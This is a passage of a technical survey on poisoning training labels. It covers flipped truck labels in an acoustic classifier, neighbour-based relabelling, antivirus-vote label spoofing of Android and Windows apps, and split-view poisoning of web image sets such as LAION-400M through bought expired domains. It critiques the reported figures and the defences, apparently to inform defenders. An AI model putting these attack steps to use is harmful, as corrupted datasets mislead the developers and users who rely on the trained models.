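Targeted label flips matter most for a class that is rare but important. Dahme (2025), in *Poisoned Acoustics*, tested this on a classifier that identifies vehicles by sound. The data were about 9,600 clips in six classes, recorded by microphones at road junctions in Melbourne. Cars made up 84.4% of the clips and trucks 2.7%. Dahme converted each clip into a spectrogram, a picture of its frequencies over time, and trained a small neural network on these images.

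The simulated attacker can edit the label files, as a labelling contractor or an insider might, and relabels truck clips as cars but leaves the audio unchanged. With 48 clips relabelled, the network classified 95.7% of test trucks as cars, averaged over three training runs. Its overall accuracy was 87.6%, the same as without the attack. Dahme reports a poisoning rate of 0.5%, or 48 of all 9,600 clips. Only about 70% of the trucks were in the training set, so if the other classes were split the same way, about 0.7% of the training clips were poisoned.

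Dahme also derives a limit on how far such an attack can reduce overall accuracy. Let β be the trucks' share of the test data and r the share of trucks that the model gets right, known as its recall for that class. Overall accuracy is the sum, over all classes, of each class's share times its recall. If an attack lowers the recall for trucks from r to r′ and leaves the other classes alone, then

loss of accuracy = β(r − r′) ≤ β.

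Even if the model misclassified every truck, accuracy would fall by at most 2.7 points. Dahme expects the same problem wherever the important class is rare, as with pedestrians in thermal images taken at night.

The bound holds for any model, but only for attacks that affect a single class, not for every attack as the paper states. An attack that also caused the network to misclassify buses could exceed it. The bound also doesn't make the attack "provably invisible", as Dahme puts it, because whether anyone would notice it depends on the size of the test set. The reported percentages fit a test set with 39 trucks, which implies about 1,440 clips and a margin of error of about 1.7 points. A fall of 2.6 points might be noticeable even in a set that size, and it would be obvious with 100,000 clips.

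### Problems with the truck result

A program that labelled every clip "car" would score 84.4%, barely below the 87.6% of Dahme's clean network. If that network recognised every car, it got only about a fifth of the other vehicles right. The always-"car" program would also score 100% on Dahme's measure of attack success without any attack, because it would label every truck a car. How much of the reported success is due to the attack therefore depends on how often the network already labelled trucks as cars.

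Dahme reports that the clean network classified approximately 0% of trucks as cars, which is hard to reconcile with the unchanged accuracy. If the clean network recognised nearly all trucks, misclassifying 96% of them after poisoning should have cut accuracy from 87.6% to about 85.0%. The poisoned network might have improved on other classes by exactly enough to compensate, the clean network might already have been mistaking trucks for something else, such as buses, or the 0% figure might be wrong.

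Work on a different set of traffic recordings makes the last possibility plausible. In *Improved Vehicle Sub-type Classification for Acoustic Traffic Monitoring*, Ashhad, Goenka and colleagues (2023) trained a network on unpoisoned recordings from Germany. It was right 94% of the time overall but recognised only 22% of trucks. Human listeners did little better and mistook 61% of truck clips for cars.

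Dahme also reports 192 relabelled trucks at the highest poisoning rate, 2%, but only about 182 trucks in the training set. If the program relabelled every truck it could find, the network had no examples labelled "truck" and could not have learned the class. Yet the success rate at that setting was 95.7%, the same as with 48 flips, and it was 94.9% at the rate in between. This could mean that 48 flips were already enough to stop the network from learning the class, or equally that the network classified most trucks as cars regardless of the labels.

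The 48 flips affected about 26% of the training trucks, well under half. They could still have had a real effect, because an attacker needs to flip half of a class only where the two classes don't overlap. Suppose a group of similar-sounding clips contains 100 trucks and 60 cars. Flipping 20 trucks makes the two labels equally common, and flipping 26 leaves 74 clips labelled "truck" and 86 labelled "car". Mixed groups like this are likely when cars outnumber trucks by 30 to one. But a clean network would also make mistakes in such groups, which again doesn't fit a starting figure of 0%.

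The bound still holds, because it follows from the definition of accuracy. Dahme's experiment therefore supports the narrower conclusion that a network can have a respectable overall score while misclassifying nearly all trucks. It doesn't establish that 48 wrong labels caused the failure. To settle that, Dahme would need to publish the clean network's results for each class and try smaller numbers of flips.

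### Changing a single prediction

An attacker may care about only one input. In *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) give the example of a loan applicant who wants a model to approve one application. They asked how few training labels such an attacker would have to change if they didn't know how the victim trains the model. In one case, the training data was 1,404 handwritten 0s and 4s, and changing two labels (0.14%) was enough that a linear classifier could classify a test image of a 0 as a 4.

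Finding the exact minimum is NP-complete, so no known method does it quickly for large datasets. Gupta and colleagues instead estimated it from above and below. For the upper estimate, they added many copies of the target image, labelled with the wrong answer they wanted, and trained a linear classifier on the enlarged set. They then counted the original training images that this classifier got wrong. Flipping those images' labels makes the whole dataset consistent with that wrong answer.

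The two-label example is extreme, since the average upper estimate for these digits was about 11 labels. Both figures show only that some linear classifier could fit the changed labels and give the wanted answer, and the victim's training may settle on a different one. When Gupta and colleagues retrained on the changed digits, they got the wanted answer only 17% of the time. On film reviews the attack succeeded 99% of the time, but it needed about 1,758 flips among 6,920 labels, a quarter of the total. A very small number of flips can therefore threaten particular predictions, but this method did not change them reliably with so few.

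### Relabelling by nearest neighbours

If similar inputs usually share a label, an input labelled differently from those most like it is suspicious. *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks* (Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu, 2018) uses this idea to sanitise training data. For each training record, the program finds the k most similar records, called its nearest neighbours. If the share of neighbours with the most common label reaches a set threshold, the program gives the record that label. Otherwise, the record keeps its own.

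With k = 5 and a threshold of 60%, a parrot photo labelled "dog" might have four nearest neighbours labelled "parrot" and one labelled "dog". The share for "parrot" is 80%, so the program changes the photo's label to "parrot".

Paudice and colleagues tested the method against a simulated attacker who knew the model and the training data, and who at each step flipped whichever label did the most harm. They used 100 training records at a time from three two-class datasets. With 20% of the labels flipped, a linear classifier's error rose by a factor of 2.8 on breast cancer data, 6.0 on handwritten 1s and 7s, and 4.5 on spam. Relabelling brought the error almost back to its clean level on all three. When there was no attack, relabelling slightly reduced accuracy because it also changed some correct labels.

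The attack favoured the defence because the most harmful flips tend to fall on records deep inside their own class, surrounded by correctly labelled neighbours. Paudice and colleagues left for future work attacks in which the flipped records support one another.

Such an attack is easy to construct. Suppose the attacker relabels six nearly identical photos of one green parrot as "dog". Each photo's five nearest neighbours are the other five, all labelled "dog", so the program leaves the wrong labels alone. If the dataset also holds a seventh, correctly labelled photo of the same bird, its nearest neighbours are probably among the six, so the defence will add another wrong label by changing this one to "dog" as well.

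*Certified Robustness of Nearest Neighbors against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (2020) proved that the result of a nearest-neighbour vote stays the same if the number of records the attacker changes is less than half the leading label's margin over the runner-up. If all five neighbours are labelled "parrot", two flips leave the result unchanged and three can reverse it. *Geometric Algorithms for k-NN Poisoning* (2023) provides an algorithm, with performance guarantees, for choosing which labels to flip when attacking this kind of vote.

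Relabelling can harm rare classes even without an attack. If most trucks in a dataset sound like cars, their nearest neighbours will be cars, and the program will relabel the trucks as cars, just as Dahme's attacker did. Paudice and colleagues expected mistaken relabelling to affect both classes about equally. That was reasonable for their datasets, where the smaller class made up at least 37% of the records, but not for one where trucks make up 2.7%. When Gupta and colleagues tried the method on their 15 datasets, it increased the average number of flips an attacker needed in only two and reduced it in the rest.

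The method also depends on how the program measures similarity. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (Dey and Islam, 2026) tested a neighbour check on CIFAR-10 against a backdoor attack that changes only labels. The attacker flips 1,500 of the 50,000 labels. In one version, nearly all the flips are from dog to cat, and the trained model then classifies dogs as cats when a faint pattern covers the photo. Dey and Islam scored each image by how many of its neighbours had a different label. They measured how often a flipped image scored as more suspicious than a correctly labelled one, where guessing would give 50%.

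The figure was 54.6% when they compared images using features from a network trained on the poisoned labels, and 96.7% using features from DINOv2, a public image network never trained on those labels. The first network had learned to place the mislabelled dogs among the cats, so their labels matched those of their neighbours.

Dey and Islam deleted the 2,728 most suspicious images and retrained, but the backdoor still worked on 54% of dog photos with the pattern, down from about 95%. Confident learning, which looks for wrong labels using a model's predicted probabilities, reduced this only to 67%, while comparing each image with the average of its labelled class reduced it to 26%. The attack was hard to remove partly because dogs and cats look alike. Dey and Islam counted 265 dog photos that an attacker could label "cat" without conflicting with the labels of most of their neighbours. No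 truck photo could be labelled "deer" in this way, and in a version of the attack aimed at trucks and deer, the neighbour check cut the success rate from nearly 100% to 9%.

### Checking each class separately

Measuring accuracy for each class is a simple way to look for a damaged one. A confusion matrix gives more detail because it compares the true classes with the model's answers, which shows which class the errors went to. The one below comes from the listening test by Ashhad and colleagues, in which 20 people each heard five clips of every kind. Each row shows what percentage of one kind of clip received each answer.

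| True class | Truck | Car | No vehicle | Motorcycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck | 38 | 61 | 0 | 1 |
| Car | 3 | 95 | 1 | 1 |
| No vehicle | 0 | 1 | 98 | 1 |
| Motorcycle | 1 | 3 | 1 | 95 |

These listeners would have scored about 93% overall on the mix of clips that Ashhad and colleagues used to test their network. But the first row shows that they mistook most of the trucks for cars.

Averaging recall over the classes with equal weight makes a similar difference. In Dahme's data, misclassifying every truck would lower overall accuracy by at most 2.7 points but this average by up to 16.7 points, because trucks are one of six classes. Random flips don't produce this gap. When logistic regression lost 7.1 points of accuracy in Khan and Abusaqer's MNIST test, its F1 score, averaged over the classes in the same way, fell by 7.2 points.

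Dahme recommends per-class scores and confusion matrices against label flipping, but the paper has no confusion matrix for either the clean or the poisoned network. *AntiFLipper* (2025) applies per-class scoring to federated learning, where many participants train a shared model on their own data and send in only their updates. The server estimates the shared model's accuracy on each class, calculates its expected accuracy on each participant's mix of classes, and treats any participant who reports a lower figure as suspect. In a test on CIFAR-10 where 40% of participants flipped all their labels, the method identified every attacker and flagged no one else. Mean accuracy was 72.0%, compared with 69.2% for the best rival method.

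Per-class checks need clean test labels, which the developer won't have if the attacker flipped truck labels before the split into training and test data. The checks also need enough examples. With 39 test trucks and a true recall of 80%, the margin of error is about 13 points either way, so a developer would notice a collapse in recall but could easily miss a fall from 80% to 70%. Clean models can also do badly on trucks, so a low score is evidence of poisoning only if an earlier, trusted model did better on the same clips.

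Cleaning the data can also inflate the score for a class the model handles poorly. Ashhad and colleagues noticed that the truck recordings their network missed were quieter, probably because the trucks had passed further from the microphone. They judged these recordings unreliable and removed 444 of the 511 truck recordings. They then made copies of the remaining 67 at different speeds and split the enlarged set randomly into training and test data. Accuracy rose to 98.95% and the score for trucks improved greatly, but the test data no longer included the quiet trucks, and copies of the same recording could appear in both the training and test data.

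Per-class checks also detect the problem late. Zhao and colleagues point out that by the time a victim notices abnormal test errors, the computing time for training has already been used, so an attacker who only wants to waste the victim's resources has succeeded. Dahme also proposes digitally signing label files, which would reveal before training starts any change made to the labels after signing, but wouldn't help if the labels were already wrong when signed.

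## Harmless programs labelled as malware

Developers of malware classifiers rarely label programs by hand. They usually copy the verdicts of antivirus products, so an attacker can get a false label into a training set without editing the label files, by supplying a program that those products misclassify.

### Labels by vote

VirusTotal is a website that scans any file a user uploads with more than 70 antivirus engines, the scanning programs inside commercial antivirus products. It stores the files, and some customers can download them along with the results. VirusTotal reports how many engines detected a file but gives no overall verdict on whether it is malicious. *MH-1M* (2025), a dataset of 1.34 million Android apps, gives the example of a file detected by 34 of 72 engines. Researchers choose a threshold and label a file "malicious" if at least that many engines flag it.

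Researchers vary widely in how many antivirus engines must flag a file before they label it malware. Zhu, Shi and colleagues, in *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines*, surveyed 115 academic papers that relied on VirusTotal. In 50 of them, a flag from one engine was enough, 15 required at least five engines, and only four required at least half of the engines. The researchers had usually chosen the threshold by hand without testing it.

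Counting votes works best when antivirus engines judge files independently, which they don't always do. In 2010 the antivirus company Kaspersky created 20 harmless programs, made its own product flag ten of them as malware, and uploaded the files to VirusTotal. Kaspersky reported that within ten days, up to 14 other vendors had also flagged those ten files. *Kaspersky Virus Total and Unacceptable Shortcuts* (2010), a post on rival company ESET's blog WeLiveSecurity, added that several of those vendors had flagged only one or two files. Kaspersky told SecurityWeek that it wanted to draw attention to vendors that block a file because others do, without examining it.

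A 2015 Reuters report, carried by Lincoln Daily News, alleged that Kaspersky had also used this weakness against competitors by anonymously sending VirusTotal doctored copies of clean files. Kaspersky denied this and said it had itself been a victim in November 2012, when an unknown party tricked it into classifying files from Tencent, Mail.ru and the gaming platform Steam as malicious. According to the report, the damage from such attacks is hard to assess because antivirus software raises false alarms for many other reasons.

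### The ransomware that would not run

MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, lists a 2020 incident called "VirusTotal Poisoning". Researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one family of ransomware, malware that encrypts a victim's files and demands payment. They found that someone had uploaded many samples of it in a short time.

The samples contained equivalent text, and their code was between 74% and 98% similar. They also had the same compile time, the moment when source code is turned into a working program. Separately produced versions would normally have different compile times. The researchers concluded that someone had run one sample through a tool that rewrites a program's instructions, producing many "mutant" variants. ATLAS lists the culprit as unknown and includes no motive.

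Many of the variants could not run, though ATLAS is inconsistent about how many. They "would not always be executable" according to its summary, but most wouldn't run according to its list of steps. Several vendors still classified them as members of the ransomware family. Whether that label is wrong depends on the classifier's task. A broken program is a bad example of software that encrypts files, but it may be a fair example of code derived from that family.

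ATLAS states that the variants poisoned the dataset that models use to recognise the family. The entry names no model, lists no references, and doesn't give the number of files or any model's accuracy before or after the uploads. AVID (2023), a database of AI failures, repeats the description without adding evidence. The incident shows that a stranger can get bulk uploads labelled as malware, but no one has published a measurement of any harm to a model.

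Harm is plausible, though. If 800 variants of one sample were added to a training set that held 200 varied samples of the same malware family, four-fifths of the family's examples would share that one sample's peculiarities. A classifier might then learn to recognise that sample well and the rest of the family less well.

### A fragment the classifier never sees

The ransomware variants came from malware, but a harmless app can be given the same label. Lan, Demetrio and colleagues (2025) showed how in *Trust Under Siege*, which an IEEE journal published in March 2026. In an attack they call label spoofing, the attacker hides a small piece of known malware in the app as a file that the app never uses. The app behaves as before, but many antivirus engines look for signatures, patterns taken from known malware, and flag any file that contains one.

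The classifier that later trains on this app receives only its features, which a program called a feature extractor takes from the file. Lan and colleagues studied three extractors common in Android research, all of which examine an app without running it:

- Drebin records which permissions, system functions and network addresses appear in the app.
- MaMaDroid follows the order in which the app calls system functions and calculates how often one kind of call leads to another.
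- MalScan maps which functions call which others and measures how central each one is in that network.

None of them reads the part of the app where the attacker puts the fragment. Write φ(x) for the features extracted from an app x, V(x) for the number of engines that flag it, and t for the voting threshold. If x′ is the app with the fragment added, then

φ(x′) = φ(x), while V(x) = 0 and V(x′) ≥ t.

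The classifier therefore receives the features of a harmless app with the label "malicious".

This attack is poisoning before pre-processing in the strict sense, because it works only if the bad record enters before feature extraction. The antivirus engines have good reason to label the raw file as malware, since it contains a piece of malware. Feature extraction then discards that piece but keeps the label, leaving a mislabelled input identical to one an attacker could make by flipping the label directly.

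The attack targets classifiers that learn from VirusTotal labels. Lan and colleagues don't assume that antivirus vendors retrain their main engines on public uploads.

### What the engines did

Lan and colleagues added fragments to about 20,000 harmless apps and uploaded a random 160 of them to VirusTotal. Engines flagged all 160, and an average of 13 of the 62 engines flagged each app (standard deviation 2). As a control, the researchers submitted 20,284 apps they had unpacked and repacked without adding a fragment. No engine flagged any of these, so the fragments must have caused the detections. VirusTotal deleted the 160 files at the researchers' request.

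An average of 13 detections meets most, but not all, of the thresholds in Zhu and colleagues' survey. A threshold of ten would label most of the 160 apps as malware in a dataset, while a threshold of 20 would label hardly any. The paper's introduction gives an average of 20 detections, which the 160-app test doesn't support, although two apps that the researchers describe separately each triggered 22 engines.

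They also tested the altered apps offline on nine phone antivirus products. Each of the 19,067 apps that installed successfully was flagged by at least one product. The paper gives the average detection rate as 2%, which can't be right, because one product in nine is already 11%. The figure may be an average of two products per app. In one case, three phone products flagged an app that the same vendors' engines on VirusTotal had passed, so a VirusTotal vote doesn't always match what the vendor's customers would see.

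### Detection after random spoofing

Lan and colleagues used about 40,000 apps, half malicious and half harmless, to test how spoofed labels affect classifiers. They trained on 80% of the apps and tested on the rest, repeating this ten times with different splits. They simulated the poisoning by changing labels in their own copy of the data, because uploading more apps might have contaminated other people's datasets. No one has yet tested the whole attack, in which a dataset builder unknowingly collects spoofed apps and trains on them.

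A malware detector is useful only if it rarely raises false alarms, so the researchers set each classifier's threshold to flag 0.1% or 1% of harmless apps. The table gives the percentage of malware that each classifier caught at these thresholds, averaged over the ten runs. Boosted trees are a series of decision trees in which each new tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones.

| Features and model | 0.1% false alarms: no poison | 1% poison | 10% poison | 1% false alarms: no poison | 1% poison | 10% poison |
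|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin, linear SVM | 60.1 | 56.9 | 39.7 | 92.4 | 91.4 | 74.6 |
| Drebin, boosted trees | 85.2 | 83.9 | 76.8 | 96.5 | 96.0 | 94.1 |
| Drebin, neural network | 54.9 | 43.3 | 6.2 | 90.3 | 88.3 | 56.6 |
| MaMaDroid, random forest | 60.0 | 56.4 | 50.1 | 85.8 | 85.0 | 83.5 |
| MalScan, random forest | 67.8 | 66.0 | 62.8 | 88.4 | 88.5 | 86.4 |

At the stricter setting, the neural network lost 11.6 percentage points, about a fifth of its detections, and the other four classifiers lost between 1.3 and 3.6 points. None of the five matches the paper's main claim that 1% poison reduces detection by 15% when few false alarms are allowed. The closest result is from a smaller experiment with 1,000 apps, where three classifiers lost an average of about 16% of their detections.

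Even these losses are uncertain. At the stricter setting, every loss from 1% poison was smaller than the standard deviation between runs. A false-alarm rate of 0.1% allows only about four false alarms among the roughly 4,000 harmless test apps, so a single unusual app can move the threshold and change how much malware the classifier catches. The 1,000-app experiment had only about 100 harmless test apps, so the same rate allowed no false alarms. The losses at 10% poison are much clearer, at least for the SVM and the neural network.

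Those percentages are shares of the whole training set, but the attacker relabels only harmless apps and so controls a larger share of them. At 1% poison, the researchers relabelled 328 apps, about 2% of the harmless ones. At 20%, their highest setting, they relabelled about 40%, not far below the half at which one-way label flips can reverse a class. The tree-based classifiers were the most robust, as the random forests were with flipped image labels.

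Poisoning can also cause more false alarms. With the threshold set to catch 95% of malware, 1% poison raised the false alarm rate from 1.7% to 2.2% for the SVM and from 0.6% to 0.7% for the boosted trees. For an app store that scans a million harmless apps, the SVM's increase would mean 5,000 more false alarms.

### Five copies of TikTok

A competitor may care more about getting one particular app blocked than about lowering overall accuracy. To simulate this, Lan and colleagues added slightly altered copies of TikTok to the training data, all labelled as malware, then tested the classifiers on the genuine app. Five copies made up 0.015% of the training set.

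At the 1% false alarm setting, five copies were enough to make four of the five classifiers label TikTok as malware in every run, and the fifth, a neural network, did so in 80% of runs. Detection of malware hardly changed, so a developer watching overall performance would have seen nothing wrong.

The results were much more mixed at the 0.1% setting. Five copies succeeded in 90% of runs with MaMaDroid features and 80% with MalScan, but never against the SVM or the boosted trees. With 100 copies, the boosted trees misclassified TikTok in 80% of runs, but the SVM never did, even with 1,000. A small number of spoofed copies can therefore be enough to get an app flagged as malware at a lenient threshold but not at a strict one.

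The researchers targeted only TikTok and created its copies by editing the extracted features, not by building real apps. A widely used app has many genuine versions, and a dataset that included them with correct labels would probably be harder to poison. A small developer's app, with one version and few users, wouldn't have that protection.

### A neighbour check and its cost

Lan and colleagues tested one defence, Deep k-NN. It resembles the relabelling method of Paudice and colleagues, but it removes a training record, rather than relabelling it, when its label disagrees with those of its k nearest neighbours. The table shows its effect against 100 copies of TikTok at the 0.1% false alarm setting. Each cell gives the percentage of malware the classifier caught, then the percentage of runs in which it misclassified TikTok.

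| Features and model | No defence | k = 3 | k = 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin, linear SVM | 61.7 / 0 | 61.3 / 0 | 64.1 / 0 |
| Drebin, boosted trees | 86.8 / 80 | 78.4 / 30 | 69.3 / 0 |
| Drebin, neural network | 54.1 / 30 | 54.1 / 60 | 57.9 / 80 |
| MaMaDroid, random forest | 55.5 / 100 | 30.1 / 70 | 9.2 / 0 |
| MalScan, random forest | 62.6 / 100 | 15.2 / 0 | 12.7 / 0 |

With k = 11, the boosted trees no longer labelled TikTok as malware and still caught 69.3% of malware, down from 86.8%. The two random forests also stopped flagging TikTok, but they were missing most malware. With MalScan features, detection had already fallen from 62.6% to 15.2% at k = 3, and a classifier that flags so little is unlikely to flag TikTok either. The same defence also reduced MalScan's detection on clean data, from 66.8% to 18.5%. At the 1% false alarm setting, all five classifiers still labelled TikTok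 as malware in at least 90% of runs.

Deep k-NN has the same weakness as relabelling, because the copies are one another's nearest neighbours. It might do better against the five-copy attack, because each copy has only four others, so a vote among 11 neighbours would include at least seven apps that aren't copies. Lan and colleagues didn't test that combination.

When 10% of the training data was randomly spoofed, the defence with k = 11 raised the neural network's detection by about 20 points at the stricter setting but lowered the boosted trees' detection by about 20. A developer would have to know whether the defence helps their model before turning it on.

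### Windows programs

Lan and colleagues recommend adding the neglected files to the features so that a classifier has access to the fragment, but this may not be enough. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Weaponizing Ground Truth*, point out that the Android attack depends on a known gap in what the extractors read. They tested Windows programs with small changes that altered the engines' verdicts but had little effect on the features, whichever parts of the file the classifier read.

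On VirusTotal, these changes raised the average number of engines flagging each of 30 harmless programs from 0 to 25.9, well above common thresholds for labelling a program as malware. Disguising malware as harmless was harder. The average for 30 malicious programs fell from 52.4 to 29.4, a level that most datasets would still label as malware.

For the training experiments, Yang and colleagues used 13 antivirus engines in their own laboratory and labelled a program malicious if at least one engine flagged it. They trained eight kinds of classifier on data that included 100 altered copies of each of 60 target programs. The classifiers misclassified the original targets 92% of the time on average. The copies made up 3.7% of the training set in total, or 0.06% per target. Average scores on ordinary test programs fell by no more than 0.15 points.

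Six existing defences did little to stop the attack, which still succeeded between 82% and 87% of the time. Five removed the 5% of training records in each class that looked most suspicious, and the sixth combined several models trained on separate parts of the data. These defences mostly detect records with unusual features, but only the labels of the altered programs were unusual.

### Checking the source of a label

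Running a program can expose labelling errors that counting votes misses. Yang and colleagues recommend it for files with few detections, a count close to the threshold or a sudden change in their verdicts. A sandbox, an isolated computer where a suspicious program can do no damage, would show that many of the mutated ransomware files don't start and that a spoofed app runs but does nothing harmful. However, some malware behaves harmlessly when it detects a sandbox, so it is safer to leave a file that passes this test out of the training set than to relabel it as harmless. Running every file would also take far longer than counting votes, and neither research team measured how much longer.

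A less demanding check compares the raw file with its extracted features. If the engines' detections point to a fragment that the extractor never reads, the classifier can't learn anything useful from the label about the extracted features. A developer can also search for apps with identical features but opposite labels. A spoofed copy of an app from Google Play has the same Drebin, MaMaDroid and MalScan features as the original, so a lookup would find the conflict if both were in the dataset. Lan and colleagues suggest a broader version of this search as future work. An attacker could evade such a search by writing a new harmless app that no one else has collected.

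A dataset builder could also compare the key used to sign an Android app with the key on the official version. Changing an app invalidates its developer's signature, so an attacker has to sign the altered copy with a different key. A mismatch identifies files that need a closer look, but it doesn't show that they are harmless, because criminals also repackage popular apps with working malware. The check doesn't work when attackers spoof their own apps, because they can sign those normally.

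Weighting the engines has limited promise. Zhu and colleagues found that groups of engines tend to give the same verdicts, so 13 votes may represent far fewer independent opinions. Giving each group one vote would correct for this. But choosing trusted engines is difficult, and the ten surveyed papers that tried it chose different engines without clear criteria. When Zhu and colleagues required nine supposedly reputable engines to agree, they missed about half of their test malware. Good engines can also flag a harmless program because they recognise a planted fragment of real malware. In Yang and colleagues' tests, Microsoft Defender flagged almost every harmless program altered to deceive it, while Kaspersky flagged 54%.

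Waiting before accepting a label removes some accidental errors. Zhu and colleagues had VirusTotal rescan 14,423 files every day for more than a year, and over half of the changes in engines' verdicts reversed the next day. Scanning a file on three consecutive days would catch these brief changes, yet 104 of the 115 papers in the survey used a single scan. Even after 50 days, only 9% of files had verdicts from all 65 engines that stayed the same for the rest of the study. A vote count is steadier than individual verdicts, but that doesn't help against spoofing, because the engines will keep detecting a known fragment. Waiting helps against spoofing only if someone investigates and corrects the error in the meantime, and it also keeps the newest malware out of the training set.

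Grouping near-duplicates would have exposed the mutated ransomware, because the samples had matching text and compile times. Yang and colleagues recommend limiting how many similar files a training set contains, or giving them less weight. The limit would have to be low, because in their experiment with 13 engines, the attack still succeeded 56% of the time when the number of altered copies per target was cut from 100 to five. Five copies of TikTok were also enough in most of Lan and colleagues' tests. Grouping wouldn't stop an attacker who spoofs hundreds of unrelated apps to reduce overall detection. A strict limit could also discard useful examples, because genuine malware families contain many similar files.

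A dataset builder can avoid relying on a vote among antivirus engines. *AndroTruth* (2025) takes its Android malware family names only from experts' technical reports, partly because engines give the same file conflicting names and change them over time. An attacker can't alter these labels by uploading files to VirusTotal. The method covers only malware that an expert has already analysed, so it suits a small, trusted test set better than a training set of millions of files.

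## Irrelevant and mislabelled pictures in web-scraped image sets

The labels in many large image sets come from words that appeared near the pictures on the web, and hardly anyone checks them. Many publishers of these sets distribute only links to the pictures, so whoever controls a link can change the picture after the publisher has recorded its label.

### Labels from searches and captions

The simplest way to build a labelled image set is to enter each label into a search engine and save the results. *Open set label noise learning with robust sample selection and margin-guided module* describes a set collected this way for the ten CIFAR-10 labels. The pictures saved under "cat" included dogs and horses, which have their own labels. Other pictures in the set fitted none of the ten labels.

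Larger sets rely on captions. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) describes how researchers built CommonPool, a set of 12.8 billion images with text. They took image addresses from snapshots of the web, along with the alt-text that website owners attach to images for people who can't see them. They removed duplicates and published a table of links and texts, so users have to download the images from the original websites.

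*Theia* (2026) describes rebuilding part of Incidents1M, another image set published as links. Many of the links were dead, and a server might return an error page under an image's file name. The download program gave a file its final name only after confirming that the file was complete. This check catches broken files, but it would not catch a different picture at the same address.

*Label Noise* (2023) gives as an example of an irrelevant input a photo of the golfer Tiger Woods labelled "tiger" in a set of animal pictures. The correct label, "golfer", isn't one of the set's labels, so the photo has to be removed rather than relabelled.

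Irrelevant pictures may be more common than mislabelled ones in web data. *Addressing out-of-distribution label noise in webly-labelled data* (2021) reports a hand check of random images from 50 classes of WebVision, a web-scraped set. Irrelevant pictures clearly outnumbered pictures that belonged to another of the 50 classes. The short list of classes probably explains part of the result, because some of the irrelevant pictures would have belonged to a class on a longer list.

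### Buying the address of a picture

A link stays in an image set even if the website's domain name expires. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, showed that an attacker can buy expired domains and put new pictures at the old addresses. They call this split-view poisoning, because anyone who later downloads the set sees different pictures from those the publisher saw.

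The attacker can mislabel pictures without changing the captions, which are fixed in the publisher's table. For example, if the new owner of an expired website replaces its photos of parrots with photos of dogs at the same addresses, everyone who downloads the set afterwards gets photos of dogs with captions about parrots. Replacing the photos with black frames would give them irrelevant inputs instead.

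An attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, about 40,000 images, for $60 a year. The table shows the share of each of seven sets that was on expired domains, and the minimum share that an attacker could control for $1,000 by buying the domains with the most images per dollar.

| Image set | Released | Links (millions) | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 0.06 | 6.48% | 0.32% |
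| FaceScrub | 2014 | 0.10 | 4.51% | 0.61% |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 | 3.70% | 0.17% |
| CC3M | 2018 | 3.3 | 1.04% | 0.08% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 | 0.71% | 0.05% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 | 1.51% | 0.10% |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2,323 | 0.29% | 0.01% |

Older sets tend to be more exposed because more of their domains have expired, but new ones are vulnerable too. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on the day of its release, $1,000 would have bought enough expired domains to control 0.1% of its images.

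The attack only affects people who download a set after the attacker buys its expired domains. To find out how many do, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains from each of ten sets and logged the requests, answering each with "not found". They counted a download only if one internet address requested at least 90% of that set's links on their domains and at least half of that address's requests were for that set. By this strict measure, they could have poisoned more than 800 downloads in six months.

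They also tested the effect on a CLIP-type model, which learns to match images with captions and can classify a new photo by finding the best-fitting description. In their own copy of LAION-400M, they replaced 1,000 images (0.00025% of the set), choosing ones whose captions suited the attack and whose domains cost no more than $1,000 in total. The model then misclassified a chosen photo in 60% of trials. A second attack, which aimed to make an image filter classify a chosen picture as unsafe, succeeded over 90% of the time. Both attacks targeted specific pictures, so the results don't show that so few replacements would reduce accuracy in general.

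Carlini and colleagues found no evidence that anyone had used the method maliciously. In CC3M, they found one domain that had changed hands and now served different pictures. The new owner, a domain speculator, returned an advertisement for every image request, so anyone downloading CC3M received irrelevant inputs by accident.

### Checking that the picture is the same

The defence they propose uses a cryptographic hash, a short code that a program computes from a file. With SHA-256, a standard method, changing one pixel gives a completely different code, and nobody knows how to construct a second file with the same code. The publisher stores the hash h of each picture along with its caption. The download program then computes the hash H(x′) of the file x′ it receives, and keeps the file only if

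H(x′) = h.

This check detects every swap made after the publisher recorded the hash. It also rejects a picture that the website has merely resized, cropped or recompressed. Even a change to a file's metadata alters the hash, as *Dataset Collections* (2026) points out in a study of medical scans.

Harmless changes to images are very common. Of the 3.3 million images in CC3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A hash check would therefore reject 1.8 million images, or 62% of those still available. An attacker with $1,000 could control roughly 2,600 images.

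A perceptual hash depends on how an image looks, so small edits change it little or not at all. *Dataset Collections* recommends perceptual hashes for finding duplicate scans. Carlini and colleagues reject them as a defence against poisoning because an attacker can alter a harmful image until its perceptual hash matches the original's. That takes some skill, though, and an unrelated photo put at the address would probably fail the check. A perceptual hash should therefore stop the crudest form of the attack while rejecting far fewer good images.

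After Carlini and colleagues contacted the maintainers of all ten sets, they added SHA-256 hashes of the images to six: CC3M, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B. PubFig and FaceScrub already had cryptographic hashes, and COYO-700M had perceptual ones. MMC4, Falcon RefinedWeb and OBELISC, which came out after the first version of the paper, had no cryptographic hashes, but CommonPool's table includes a hash for each image.

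Hashes only help people who check them. Carlini and colleagues looked at the six most popular download scripts for each of PubFig and FaceScrub, and found that only one script per set checked hashes. They also added a checking option to img2dataset, which made about three-quarters of the requests to their domains. According to PyPI's *img2dataset* page, the option is off by default, and some of the images it rejects "are actually still good". By default, the tool computes and saves a SHA-256 hash of each download, so users can compare these with the original hashes later if the publisher has supplied them.

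Even if the hash matches, the caption may have been wrong from the start, so a developer has to compare it with the picture to check it.

### Which kind of error does more harm

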